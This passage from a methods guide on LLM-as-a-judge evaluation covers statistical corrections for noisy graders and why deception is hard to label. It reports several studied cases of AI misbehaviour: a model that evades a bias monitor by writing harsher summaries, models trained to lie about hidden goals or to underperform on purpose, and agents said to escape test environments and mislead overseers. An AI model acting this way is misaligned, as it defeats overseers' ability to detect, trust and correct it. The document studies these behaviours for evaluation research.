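The order of the last three margins reflects general results. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that when the labelled cases are a random sample of the outputs and both samples are large, PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the grader is perfect. For yes-or-no labels, no method can be more precise than PPI++ without further assumptions. In their simulations, when the grader's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

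For the support assistant, 3,000 random labels would give the following margins around the true rate of 1.3%, assuming a very large number of graded conversations:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.40 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.67 points |
| PPI | 0.53 points |
| PPI++ | 0.35 points |

An evaluator with these labels would do better to ignore the grader than to use it with Rogan-Gladen or ordinary PPI. PPI++ helps, but only about as much as 1,100 more labels would.

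Real graders sometimes help even less. Chen and colleagues estimated how often people on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous models, preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals. They used labels for a random 10% of the comparisons, or 41 to 49 per pair of models. The 90% intervals were 27–30 points wide with PPI++ and 76–96 with Rogan-Gladen. The ordinary formula, applied to the labels alone, would give intervals about 24–26 points wide, so the graders seem to have contributed little or nothing.

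*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* works out when the Rogan-Gladen correction beats using the same number of labels for a plain human estimate. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are correct. None of the seven graders it tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

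### When the failure rate changes

Unlike PPI, Rogan-Gladen doesn't need the labelled cases to contain failures in the same proportion as the outputs being scored. It assumes only that the grader passes wrong answers at the same rate in both sets, and likewise fails right answers at the same rate in both. PPI assumes that the grader's average error is the same in both sets, but that average changes whenever the mix of right and wrong answers does.

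In the example with 200 labels, the grader passed 93% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. Suppose the evaluator uses those labels to correct the score of a weaker model that is right 40% of the time. If the grader's error rates haven't changed, it will mark 67% of the weaker model's answers correct. PPI subtracts the 10-point bias measured on the original model and gives an estimate of 57%, while Rogan-Gladen recovers the true 40%.

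An evaluator should therefore use PPI++ if they can label a fresh random sample every time. If they have to reuse old labels while the failure rate changes, they need the Rogan-Gladen estimator, even though its interval is wider.

### Reusing one model's error rates on another

It is tempting to measure a grader's error rates once and use them for every model on a leaderboard. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, calls this shared calibration and shows how it can go wrong. When two models share the same error rates, the Rogan-Gladen estimate of the difference between them simplifies to:

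difference in the grader's pass rates / *J*

Dividing by *J* is meant to restore a real difference that the grader's mistakes have shrunk, but it also enlarges any difference unrelated to correctness. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but the grader passes one 5 points more often because of that model's style. The corrected difference is about 6 points if *J* is 0.8, but 50 points if *J* is 0.1.

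Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key supplied the true accuracies. The graders saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether it led to the correct answer. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen 2.5's correct reasoning but 75% of Gemma 3's. Mistral Large's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

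| Method | Biology (true difference +4.8) | Mathematics (true difference +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen with separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

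On biology, the uncorrected score put the wrong model ahead, and shared calibration more than doubled the error. Separate error rates removed most of the bias but left an interval too wide to be useful, even with twice as many labels. PPI++ put the right model ahead, but its interval still did not contain the true difference. This miss may partly be bad luck, since Fiedler divided the questions into labelled and unlabelled sets only once.

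Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals. A clear difference is a reason not to share error rates, but a small one doesn't make sharing safe. On mathematics, the interval for the difference in *J* included zero, yet the shared correction showed a clear lead for Qwen although the models were practically tied.

A grader can have the same Youden's *J* (sensitivity + specificity − 1) on two models' answers but different error rates. Suppose that, counting correct answers as positive, its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 70% on the first model's answers, while both are 80% on the second's. *J* is 0.6 in both cases, but applying the second model's rates to the first would raise the first model's estimated accuracy by 17 percentage points. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, as well as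 *J*.

These results come from one single-author preprint, and biology was the worst of its four subjects. But checking whether two models can share error rates requires labels for both, so the first comparison saves much less labelling than expected. Later comparisons need fewer labels if the error rates are stable and the evaluator reuses them.

### Which cases to label

It can be too easy to score well on a labelled set. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, measured how often 12 open models invent citations. A program looked up each citation in databases, and a grader with web access re-examined those the databases hadn't confirmed. The preregistered plan required the grader to agree with hand labels at least 90% of the time before it could be used at scale. On 50 citations, agreement was 96%.

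However, 88% of those citations were real, so a rule that always answers "real" would have scored 88%. The system labelled only four more citations correctly than this rule would have, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.125). That *p*-value also implies that the system correctly labelled four of the six fabricated citations. With so few fabricated citations, its true sensitivity could be between 22% and 96%.

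Naboulsi therefore drew a second sample of 150 citations with many more fabrications. He labelled them without seeing the system's evidence and weighted the results to represent the full collection. The system's accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 54.6% for always answering "real". This time the difference was far too large to be due to chance. The system caught 78% of the 73 fabrications. The fall from 96% to 71.9% doesn't mean the system got worse, because the citations came from different models and the labelling procedure was stricter.

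The second sample also revealed an error that the first had missed. The grader never checked citations that the databases had confirmed, and only 12 of the 20 sampled from this group were correct. Naboulsi had the grader review 6,852 citations at risk of this error, which raised the share of answers containing a fabricated citation from 30.2% to 33.6%. One person made all the hand labels, so nobody knows how often a second reviewer would have agreed.

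An enriched sample has to be weighted because it no longer resembles the full collection. Suppose reviewers label 150 of the support assistant's 300 flagged conversations and 150 of the 9,700 unflagged ones. They find 51 leaks in the first group and one in the second. Each flagged conversation in the sample represents 2 in the full collection, and each unflagged one represents about 65.

| | Raw count from the 300 labels | Weighted |
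|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations with a leak | 17% | 1.7% |
| Sensitivity | 98% | 61% |
| Specificity | 60% | 98% |

The unweighted figures are badly wrong, and the weighted sensitivity is still very uncertain because it depends on the single leak that reviewers found in the unflagged sample. If they had found none, the estimate would have been 100%, even though up to about 2% of the unflagged conversations, or 190, could still have contained leaks.

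When a behaviour is rare, checking every flag and measuring sensitivity on separate cases often takes less labelling. If people check all 300 flags and confirm 103 leaks, the evaluator no longer needs the specificity. She divides the confirmed rate of 1.03% by the sensitivity of 80%, which again gives 1.3%. With sensitivity measured on 100 known leaks, the 95% interval is about 1.0% to 1.6%. This method uses 400 labelled cases and gives a much narrower interval than the 3,100 labels above. But she has to check the flags in every new run, while she can reuse a measured specificity as long as it stays the same.

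### Using error rates from planted cases

Known leaks are scarce, so the obvious way to get more is to plant them. The Rogan-Gladen correction can be used with planted leaks because it works with any proportion of failures in the labelled set, even half. But the grader has to catch planted leaks as often as natural ones, and raise false alarms on the labelled clean cases as often as on ordinary clean conversations.

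Planted errors are often easier to find than natural ones. Suppose the grader catches 95% of planted leaks but only 60% of natural ones, with a specificity of 98%. How much this matters depends on how common the behaviour is:

| Share of outputs flagged | Estimate with planted sensitivity (95%) | Estimate with natural sensitivity (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 52% | 83% |

When a behaviour is rare, an evaluator can use a sensitivity measured on planted examples if she reports a range. If planted leaks are easier to catch than natural ones, the corrected rate is too low, so she can present it as a lower estimate. When the behaviour is common, the same mismatch can make the result unusable, but she has little reason to rely on planted failures because natural ones are easy to collect.

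Reusing the specificity measured on clean twins is riskier. A grader may raise fewer false alarms on clean twins, which people have carefully corrected, than on ordinary conversations. If specificity were 99% on clean twins and 98% on real conversations, using the clean-twin figure would give an estimate of 2.5% for the support assistant instead of 1.3%. Measuring specificity on real outputs is better, and it is straightforward for a rare behaviour because nearly every randomly chosen output is clean.

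A grader may also make more errors on long conversations than on short ones. If the planted set has a different mix of lengths from the real outputs, its overall error rates won't apply to them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests estimating error rates for each group, correcting each group's score, and then combining the corrected scores. This requires enough labels in each group to estimate its error rates.

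### When labels go out of date

A grader can change during a single run. Naboulsi's grader judged 31,980 citations. After about the first half, the share it judged without any recorded checking rose from 1.6% to 12.9%, and the share it labelled fabricated rose from 37% to 49%. The checking later returned to normal, but the share labelled fabricated was still 50%. The mix of citations had hardly changed, so the cause was probably the grader or its web tools.

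Naboulsi reran the grader on 500 citations from the first two periods, using identical prompts, to separate changes in the grader from changes in the citations. After weighting, about 17% of the first period's verdicts changed, and 16% of the second's. He found no sign that the changes affected some of the compared prompts more than others, though the sample was too small to rule that out.

An evaluator who changes or replaces the grader can run the new one on the stored cases without collecting more human labels, because the correct answers haven't changed. New outputs may need new labels, because the stored cases may no longer represent the errors that the grader makes on those outputs.

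An evaluator planning a correction can work through these decisions:

1. **Sample size.** When about half the outputs pass, 200 random labels alone give a margin of about 7 points and 400 give about 5. For a rare behaviour, calculate how many clean cases the specificity requires before starting. If that is too many, label the flags instead.
2. **Random or enriched.** Use a random sample with PPI++ if it will contain at least a few dozen of both successes and failures. Otherwise enrich the sample, record each case's chance of selection, and weight the results.
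3. **Re-running the grader.** Run it on the stored labelled set whenever its version, instructions or tools change, and at regular intervals during a long run.
4. **Relabelling.** Collect new labels when the model under test, the tasks or the style of the answers changes. A change in the failure rate alone makes old labels unsuitable for PPI++, but Rogan-Gladen can still use them.

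## Recognising when no independent measurement exists

Every correction in the previous section needs cases with known answers. For the support assistant, a reviewer can supply them by reading a conversation and checking whether it contains another customer's details. To measure how often the assistant lies, the reviewer also has to know what the assistant believed, and the conversation doesn't contain that. More reviewers wouldn't help, so an evaluator should check whether reviewers can answer her question from the conversations before she pays for labels.

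### A test for whether a reference exists

An evaluator can ask what observation would show a label to be wrong without relying on the model's answers or an interpretation of its behaviour. If she can name one, making that observation gives her an independent reference. If she can't, the label is an inference, and someone else may draw a different inference from the same evidence.

| Claim | Observation that would show it to be wrong | Does a reference exist? |
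|---|---|---|
| The code runs | The program crashes | Yes |
| The agent deleted the file | The file is still on the disk | Yes |
| The report matches the log | The log contradicts a figure or an action in the report | Yes, though a person may have to read the report |
| The answer is toxic | None, until the evaluator specifies whose judgment counts; then a survey of those people | Only for the more specific claim |
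| The model believed its answer was false | None | No |
| The model meant to mislead | None | No |

Comparing a report with a log sometimes requires judgment about wording, but not a theory of the model's mind. In the Truthgate pilot, for instance, anyone could confirm that nine agents had edited a test and said so.

Many claims combine parts that can be measured independently with parts that can't. "The agent lied about deleting the file" includes the claims that the file is still there, that the agent's message says otherwise, that the agent believed the message was false, and perhaps that it wanted to deceive the user. A program can check the first two. If an evaluator reports those separately, they remain valid findings even if nobody ever establishes what the agent believed or wanted.

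The idea behind the test has a philosophical counterpart in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026), which calls an output answerable to the extent that a discrepancy between it and the world can affect whether people accept, correct or withdraw it. The paper's example is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". If it comes from a calibrated instrument, people can use logs and test standards to find a mistake, but nothing in the process would expose one if a language model wrote the sentence because such numbers are common in laboratory reports. Similarly, if someone wrongly labels a program as crashing, the next person to run it will notice, but a wrong label of "deceptive" may stay in a dataset permanently.

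Researchers who study lying in people apply a similar standard. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) reports that the field defines ground truth as facts confirmed by direct observation or measurement rather than inferred, and that labels based on people's impressions are error-prone. An experimenter who watches a man put a coin in his pocket can label his denial a lie, because it is safe to assume that he knows the coin is there. Labelling a language model's statement a lie requires a similar assumption about knowledge, which is often the hardest part to defend.

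### Why researchers can't yet label deception with confidence

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, make the fullest case that this is a serious obstacle. All three work at Google DeepMind. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To find out whether a deception detector works, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.
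2. Strategic deception means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve some outcome. Labelling an answer deceptive therefore attributes both a belief and a goal to the model.
3. The same answer could come from a trained reflex, from role-play, or from a model whose belief has changed.
4. The evidence about current models seldom rules out all of these explanations.
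5. Researchers therefore lack the labelled examples they need.

A reflex can mislead people even when there is no intent to deceive. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens the door. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts on a belief about what the opponent will think. Smith and colleagues apply this distinction to a model that summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which makes the decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor.

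This could be a plan to conceal information, or just a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect that it is a habit, because the training task was so narrow. One test would be to vary what the model is told about the monitor. If it kept writing the same summaries after being told that nobody would check them for bias, habit would be the better explanation.

The role-play example comes from MASK, an honesty benchmark. A prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who knows about a security breach, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its ramrod posture and unwavering gaze, and told the president that the documents were safe. MASK's rule labels this dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. But an actor who says false lines isn't trying to fool the audience, and Gemini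 may have treated the prompt as a writing exercise.

Two further results support that reading. When the researchers asked Gemini to guess the job of whoever wrote such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications. Telling it to stop role-playing nearly always made it drop the character. But asking who wrote a prompt may lead a model to detect signs of artificiality that it did not detect while answering, so the evidence is only circumstantial.

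To illustrate a changed belief, Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a rival model. Telling it to stop role-playing didn't make it revert to its real name. It reverted only when given strong contrary evidence or prompts resembling those people use to bypass a model's safeguards. When told "Pretend you are Qwen" instead, it reverted easily. An evaluator could still label its claims in the first case as lies, since Gemini normally gives its real name.

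The researchers conclude that the plain instruction probably changed the model's belief about its identity. The contrast suggests this, but a model could also treat "You are Qwen" as an instruction it must keep following and "Pretend" as a role it may drop. Observations like those in the table can't distinguish between these explanations.

People face a similar problem with animals, but they usually know what an animal wants. If a hungry dog ignores a covered bowl, an observer can infer that it doesn't know there is food inside. Smith and colleagues point out that beliefs, desires and actions form a triad in which knowing two helps to infer the third. With a language model, researchers are unsure of both the beliefs and the desires. In an ordinary conversation the model only talks, so they also have no separate action to compare with its words.

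The argument's conclusion is limited. Smith and colleagues think deception in AI systems is identifiable in principle, as it is in intelligent animals, and that better examples could be built. The fourth premise is also a claim about the evidence available in late 2025, so newer work could overturn it.

### Five workarounds

#### Detecting falsehoods instead of intent

Researchers could ignore the model's goals and ask only whether it said something it believed was false. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, and a detector for them would catch many deceptive answers. But to label the statements, researchers must still attribute a belief to the model, which is difficult when its answer may reflect a reflex, role-play or a changed belief. The detector would also miss a model that misleads people with true statements.

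Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, adopt this approach and state what they will accept as evidence that a model believes something. Any one of three conditions is enough:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the output of a tool.
- The model gives that answer reliably under neutral conditions, and contradicts it only when the prompt adds some pressure or incentive.
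- The model could have done well in training only by absorbing it.

The condition about evidence in the conversation comes closest to passing the test. If a tool reports that a file still exists and the agent then says the file is gone, a program can find the contradiction. We still have to assume that the model took in the tool's output, which is usually reasonable for a capable model. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected 163,016 transcripts with labels of this kind, in which the text settles whether the answer is a knowing falsehood. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, but they did so by comparing the labels with the verdicts of another language model, Claude Fable 5.

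Games can provide similar labels. *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses five simulated settings, including a bluffing game and a car sale, in which a program has access to the full state and can label deceptive moves automatically. The researchers never tell the model to deceive, although deception would help it. The model therefore can't be deceiving because it was told to, but a model cast as a car dealer may still deceive because it is acting out the role.

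#### Labels from the chain of thought

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model writes that it will deceive the user and then does so, few people would dispute labelling the answer deceptive. Smith and colleagues regard this as sound evidence for current models, but a dataset built this way labels every unstated deception as honest. A detector could then score well by recognising mentions of deception in the chain of thought, and fail on a model that deceives without writing about it.

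The same gap affects graders that read the reasoning. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) uses a learned monitor that returns "none" when the evidence doesn't clearly distinguish deception from an innocent explanation. Under the monitor's instructions, "none" doesn't certify the response as correct or safe. The analysis still codes "none" as 0 and deception as 1, so the zeros include both honest answers and doubtful ones.

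Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) explain in *Did you lie?* that proving a test case is a lie requires showing that the model believes the opposite of what it says, which is already a form of lie detection. A test set can therefore contain only lies that some method can already detect. The researchers trained 13 models to deny hidden behaviours and kept only examples in which the model's reasoning revealed the relevant belief.

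Cooney and colleagues then tested four detectors. A language model that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82, where guessing gives 0.5. The other three, which didn't rely on the reasoning, had medians between 0.50 and 0.65. Cooney and colleagues attribute part of the 0.82 to their selection of examples, since they had removed the lies that this detector would miss.

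#### Training a known belief into a model

Researchers who train a model to hold a belief can't assume that it now holds it, because training directly shapes the model's behaviour and may produce a habit without the corresponding belief. To find out whether the belief took hold, they have to use the same questions and tests that they would use on any other model. Smith and colleagues cite work by Slocum and others in which training on invented documents sometimes implanted a belief and sometimes didn't, with implausible beliefs more likely to fail.

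Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available models with implanted behaviours and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. In AuditBench, for example, the developers had checked only the behaviour. That check is enough to test whether an audit finds the behaviour, but not to test a lie detector.

A belief is easier to verify when it has consequences beyond the answer itself. Cooney and colleagues trained some of their models to believe that the user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. They then asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to a bakery. The verb ending in French depends on the speaker's gender, and one model used the feminine form although nothing in the request indicated the user's gender.

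Across many such tasks, the models based on Qwen 3.5 behaved consistently with the implanted belief in 60% of cases, and those based on Qwen 3.6 in 78%. An earlier model from another group, also trained to believe that the user was female, assumed a male user 23% of the time. The newer results are much better evidence than the answer to a single question about gender, but a general tendency to use feminine forms would produce many of the same answers.

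#### Studying cases in the wild

Agents that do real work give observers more evidence than chatbots do. If an agent tells its user that it has stopped a program and then renames the program so that it is harder to find, the action contradicts the words. Cases that arise in real work also avoid the artificial prompts that invite role-play. But they have more possible explanations, including confusion about the instructions or a habit that training happened to reward.

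In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that the models of the time never deceived strategically in natural settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues have since pointed to more cases, from 2026, in which agents escaped their test environments, hacked companies and governments, and tried to mislead people. They describe the agents as "seemingly aware" that their overseers would object. Although the intrusions are documented, the agents' awareness still has to be inferred.

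#### Hoping that simple cases generalise

A detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues accept this, but point out that confirming it would require labelled examples of strategic deception. Developers would need that confirmation before taking a step as serious as halting a release because of the detector's warning.

Results from 2026 are mixed. In the study by Cooney and colleagues, the three detectors that didn't read the reasoning had median balanced accuracies of 0.81–0.85 on models prompted to lie, far above their results on models trained to lie. Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested detectors trained on their much larger dataset, using seven of Cooney's models and one of their own for the tests. Their main detector had a median AUC (the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest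 answer) of 90.8%. Cooney's three detectors had scored 62–75% on the same measure, though the two studies prepared their test cases differently.

This is progress in generalising from simple lies to some that the visible answer alone doesn't reveal, but the problem with the labels remains. A Claude model that knew each hidden goal labelled the denials. The tests include only lies that a second monitor also flagged from the chain of thought, so another method can still detect all of them. A much simpler method did about as well as the trained detector. Asking the model whether it had been truthful, and comparing the probabilities it gave to the possible replies, had a median AUC of 91.3%.

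### Measuring the activations instead

Someone might object that a model's beliefs must be somewhere in the machine and are as measurable as a temperature. While a network runs, it produces millions of internal numbers, called activations, which correspond to physical states of a computer chip. Researchers can record them exactly, which nobody can do with a human brain.

Researchers can measure a model's activations, but they need a decoder to infer beliefs from them. The decoder is usually a small classifier called a probe, trained on activations from examples labelled honest or dishonest. Researchers then need further labelled examples to measure how often the probe is wrong. If those labels depend on inferences about belief, the probe's measured accuracy depends on those inferences too.

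The height of a column of mercury became a measure of temperature only after people had marked where it stood in melting ice and boiling water, which they could recognise without a thermometer. For a belief probe, the closest equivalent is a falsehood that contradicts plain evidence in the conversation. Such cases can calibrate the probe for similar falsehoods, but they don't establish that it still works on a hidden goal, where no one can check the reading.

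Probes can also learn something that is only correlated with belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies a truth probe to models playing people from the past, including to statements that people of the time believed. The researchers trained the probe on plain true and false sentences, and it could still rank true sentences above false ones in a chat, with an AUC of 0.92 for one model and 0.99 for another. But they warn that it may track how coherent or likely a sentence is. True sentences tend to be more likely than false ones, so a high AUC on ordinary facts doesn't show which of these the probe tracks. The two explanations would predict different scores for an outdated belief that sounds plausible.

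Two results from Hollinsworth and colleagues show what happens when a probe and a label disagree. They trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With free users, it behaved like the original model. The probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials to business customers, with a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 2% of its denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the character the model adopts with free users "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe was right not to flag these denials, but if the model still knew about the goal, the probe missed nearly all of its lies to free users.

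The other model deliberately does badly when asked a mathematics question in English. The probe did poorly on this model's denials, with an AUC of 63%. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe is working properly and that the model may not believe it has this goal when merely asked about it. They report that the AUC rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the behaviour, which fits their explanation.

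However, the test used only denials that a monitor had flagged as lies based on the model's written reasoning. Cooney and colleagues had also found that models of this type reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new mathematics questions. The reasoning and the activations therefore support different labels. When a thermometer and a forecast disagree, a second thermometer can usually show which is right. Here the researchers used activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another network's activations, so their second instrument was another learned decoder.

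A simple mistake in a decoder can go unnoticed until someone repeats the work. Cooney and colleagues re-examined a well-known 2025 probe that had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. The code had set the alarm threshold from word fragments instead of whole answers. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

A model may also have no single internal representation of deception for a probe to find. Smith and colleagues compare deception with a discovered attack in chess, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. A program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks without any internal part that represents them. Likewise, a model's deceptive answers could have many separate causes. It is therefore risky to treat a probe's failure to detect deception as evidence of honesty.

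Belief may still become measurable. Reynolds notes that the concept of fever improved as people compared patients' sensations, thermometers and records, and revised each in light of the others. Methods for measuring belief could improve in a similar way. Researchers can already inject a known concept into a network's activations, which supplies a small part of the missing answer key. But temperature measurements became trustworthy because different methods could correct one another. Methods for reading beliefs are less able to do this because, in 2026, they still mostly take their labels from each other.

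### When more than one rating is right

Toxicity also lacks an instrument, but for a different reason. Two careful people may disagree about whether a joke is toxic because they come from different cultures or because the instructions are vague. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls a rating task indeterminate when items can have more than one correct rating. Evaluators usually reduce several human ratings to one "gold" label, often by majority vote, then measure how often a grader agrees with it.

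Guerdan and colleagues separate three causes of variation in human ratings. Raters may interpret an item differently, make careless mistakes, or consider two answers reasonable but have to choose one. A majority vote mixes all three. For example, the same even split over whether a comment is toxic could occur because half the raters are sure that it is and half are sure that it isn't, or because every rater thinks both answers are defensible and picks one at random.

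Guerdan and colleagues prove that an evaluator can't use votes alone to recover what raters considered reasonable unless the options cover every such judgment. The evaluator can add a "maybe" option for raters who find both "yes" and "no" reasonable, or let raters select a "response set" of every answer they would accept.

Forcing a choice between "toxic" and "not toxic" can lead an evaluator to pick the wrong grader. Suppose that 60 of 100 comments are clear and the other 40 could reasonably be given either label. People label those 40 "not toxic". Grader A interprets every comment as people do, but labels the 40 ambiguous ones "toxic". Grader B misjudges 15 of the clear comments, but labels the ambiguous ones "not toxic".

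| | Agreement when raters must choose one answer | Agreement when raters select every reasonable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 60% | 100% |
| Grader B | 85% | 85% |

Ordinary validation would select Grader B. Guerdan and colleagues found a similar effect when they used five commercial language models to grade the toxicity of online comments. The usual method selected a grader that performed 34% worse than the one their method selected. This result covers only one dataset and one property, and their analysis assumes that all raters make mistakes at the same rate and resolve doubtful cases the same way. Still, it shows that the form of the question can matter as much as the choice of model.

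The problem also affects the corrections in the previous section. Prediction-powered inference treats each human label as the truth, so it would correct a grader towards answers that people gave only because they had to choose. The evaluator also has to decide what share of raters must call a comment toxic for it to count as toxic. The comment dataset uses a cutoff of 50%, which Guerdan and colleagues describe as a policy decision. The evaluator would still have to choose a cutoff even with enough data to estimate the share of raters accurately.

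Once an evaluator has made these choices, toxicity has a reference. A survey can disprove the claim that at least half of adult users in Kenya would call an answer toxic. The survey works because toxicity, defined this way, is a matter of how those users judge the answer. What people think about a model doesn't determine what it believes, so if a thousand raters agreed that an answer was a lie, the evaluator would know how dishonest the answer looks but could still be wrong about what the model believed.

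### Construct validity

When a property cannot be measured directly, evaluators have to argue that their indirect measure captures it. Psychologists call the strength of that argument construct validity. Perrier proposes using the methods of physical measurement for hardware signals and those of psychology for properties such as scheming. A psychologist with a new extraversion questionnaire can check whether it covers the relevant behaviour, whether irrelevant changes affect the score, and whether the score predicts what people do later.

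A measure can accurately capture a narrower property than its name suggests. In one MASK case, the model plays an assistant for a church with a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks whether the staff know of any rodents. The model admits they do, then invents a pest control company and claims the problem is nowhere near the sanctuary. MASK labels the answer honest because the label depends only on whether the model lied about the staff's awareness. Smith and colleagues found that graders who considered the whole transcript often disagreed with MASK's labels. They add that these disagreements matter less for MASK's main purpose, which is to compare how often different models lie.

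Correct labels can also be useless for validating a grader. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) discusses labels based on how each item was produced. Suppose an evaluator tells a model to lie for some answers and be truthful for others, and every resulting label is correct. If the lies happen to be longer, a program that counts words can match the labels perfectly. A grader that also matches them may have detected dishonesty or merely length. The paper uses the term "validation power" for how much room a set of labels leaves for a grader to outperform surface features. If word count alone matches 99% of the labels, a grader's 99% agreement is no evidence that it can tell lies from honest answers.

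Prediction is a stronger check. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) asks whether attributing a belief to a model helps an observer predict what it will do in new situations. It treats the answer to a prompt as a good or bad measurement of a hidden belief, not as the belief itself. On a set of decision problems, models' stated probabilities were relatively good measurements, especially for the most capable models. This supports asking a model directly when it has no reason to mislead. If a model had a reason to hide a belief, it would have the same reason to misstate its probability.

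*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists four sources of evidence about strategic deception: how behaviour changes with the incentive to deceive, what the chain of thought contains, whether actions match stated intentions, and what probes find inside the network. Each can support the claim that a score reflects deception but can also fail for reasons already described. Agreement among them is stronger evidence if they don't share labels or assumptions.

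An evaluator can also choose wording that matches the evidence. Reporting a sensitivity of 90% "for lies" implies that someone knew which answers were lies. If the labels came from a language model reading the chain of thought, the figure is the sensitivity for answers that the model labels as lies, and the evaluator should state this beside the number.

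## Working without a reference

An evaluator who has no independent answer can still learn something about a model or a grader. Of three methods, causing a state inside the model and asking about it gives the strongest evidence, because she knows what she put in. Checking whether related outputs fit together gives weaker evidence, because she knows how they should relate but not which is right. Comparing several graders with one another gives the weakest, because she learns only where they agree.

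### Causing a state and asking about it

Nobody can look up what a model believes, but researchers can change its activations and then know exactly what they changed. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls this concept injection. The procedure is:

1. Record the model's activations when someone asks it to talk about dust, and subtract the average for requests about other words. The difference is a direction that represents dust.
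2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject thoughts into its network.
3. Add the direction, at a chosen strength, to one layer of the network while the model reads the question and answers.
4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about.
5. Repeat with nothing added (a sham trial), and with a random direction in place of the concept.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. To succeed, it had to report an injected thought before writing the word for it, and then name the thought correctly. The order matters because a model that has already written an out-of-place word, such as "amphitheaters", can infer the injection from its own text. Another Claude model judged which answers met these conditions. In 100 trials with no injection, Opus 4.1 never claimed to detect anything, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below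 3%. Random directions had no effect at the strength used for concepts, but at a higher strength the model noticed them in 9 of 100 trials.

An injection might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

When a model is asked whether it detects an internal state, a "no" is weak evidence that the state is absent. After an injection of "ocean", one model denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found features inside a network that seem to produce "no" by default and suppress detection.

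### Removing the injection before asking

Lindsey's injections were still active while the model answered, so they could have affected the answer directly. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) avoided this by switching the injection off before asking about it. They used an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and injected a concept only while it processed an opening exchange. The text was the same with and without an injection, so any difference in the answers had to come from the activations stored during the opening exchange.

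The researchers measured the probability that the model's next word would be "yes". Averaged over 16 versions of the prompt, injecting a concept raised that probability by 21.1 percentage points, while random noise of the same size raised it by 0.24. But in one version, noise raised it by 10.9 points and concepts by 45.1, which is a reason to run the noise control on every prompt.

The prompt's wording strongly affected the results. With a plain description of the experiment, an injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also explained how a model could access its earlier activations, an injection raised that probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. The same explanation made a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, answer "yes" in 97% of trials with no injection.

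Injections also shifted the answers to some unrelated questions that confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. A change in "yes" answers could therefore partly reflect uncertainty. Asking which concept was injected is a better test. The model had to choose from a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts, and the researchers read its choice from a layer near the end of the network. With the explanatory prompt, it chose "programming" in 99.7% of the trials where that was correct, but also in many where it wasn't. Its average accuracy across the nine concepts was 43%, and it almost never identified cats or bread. Its choices carried 1.05 of the 3.17 bits needed to identify every concept.

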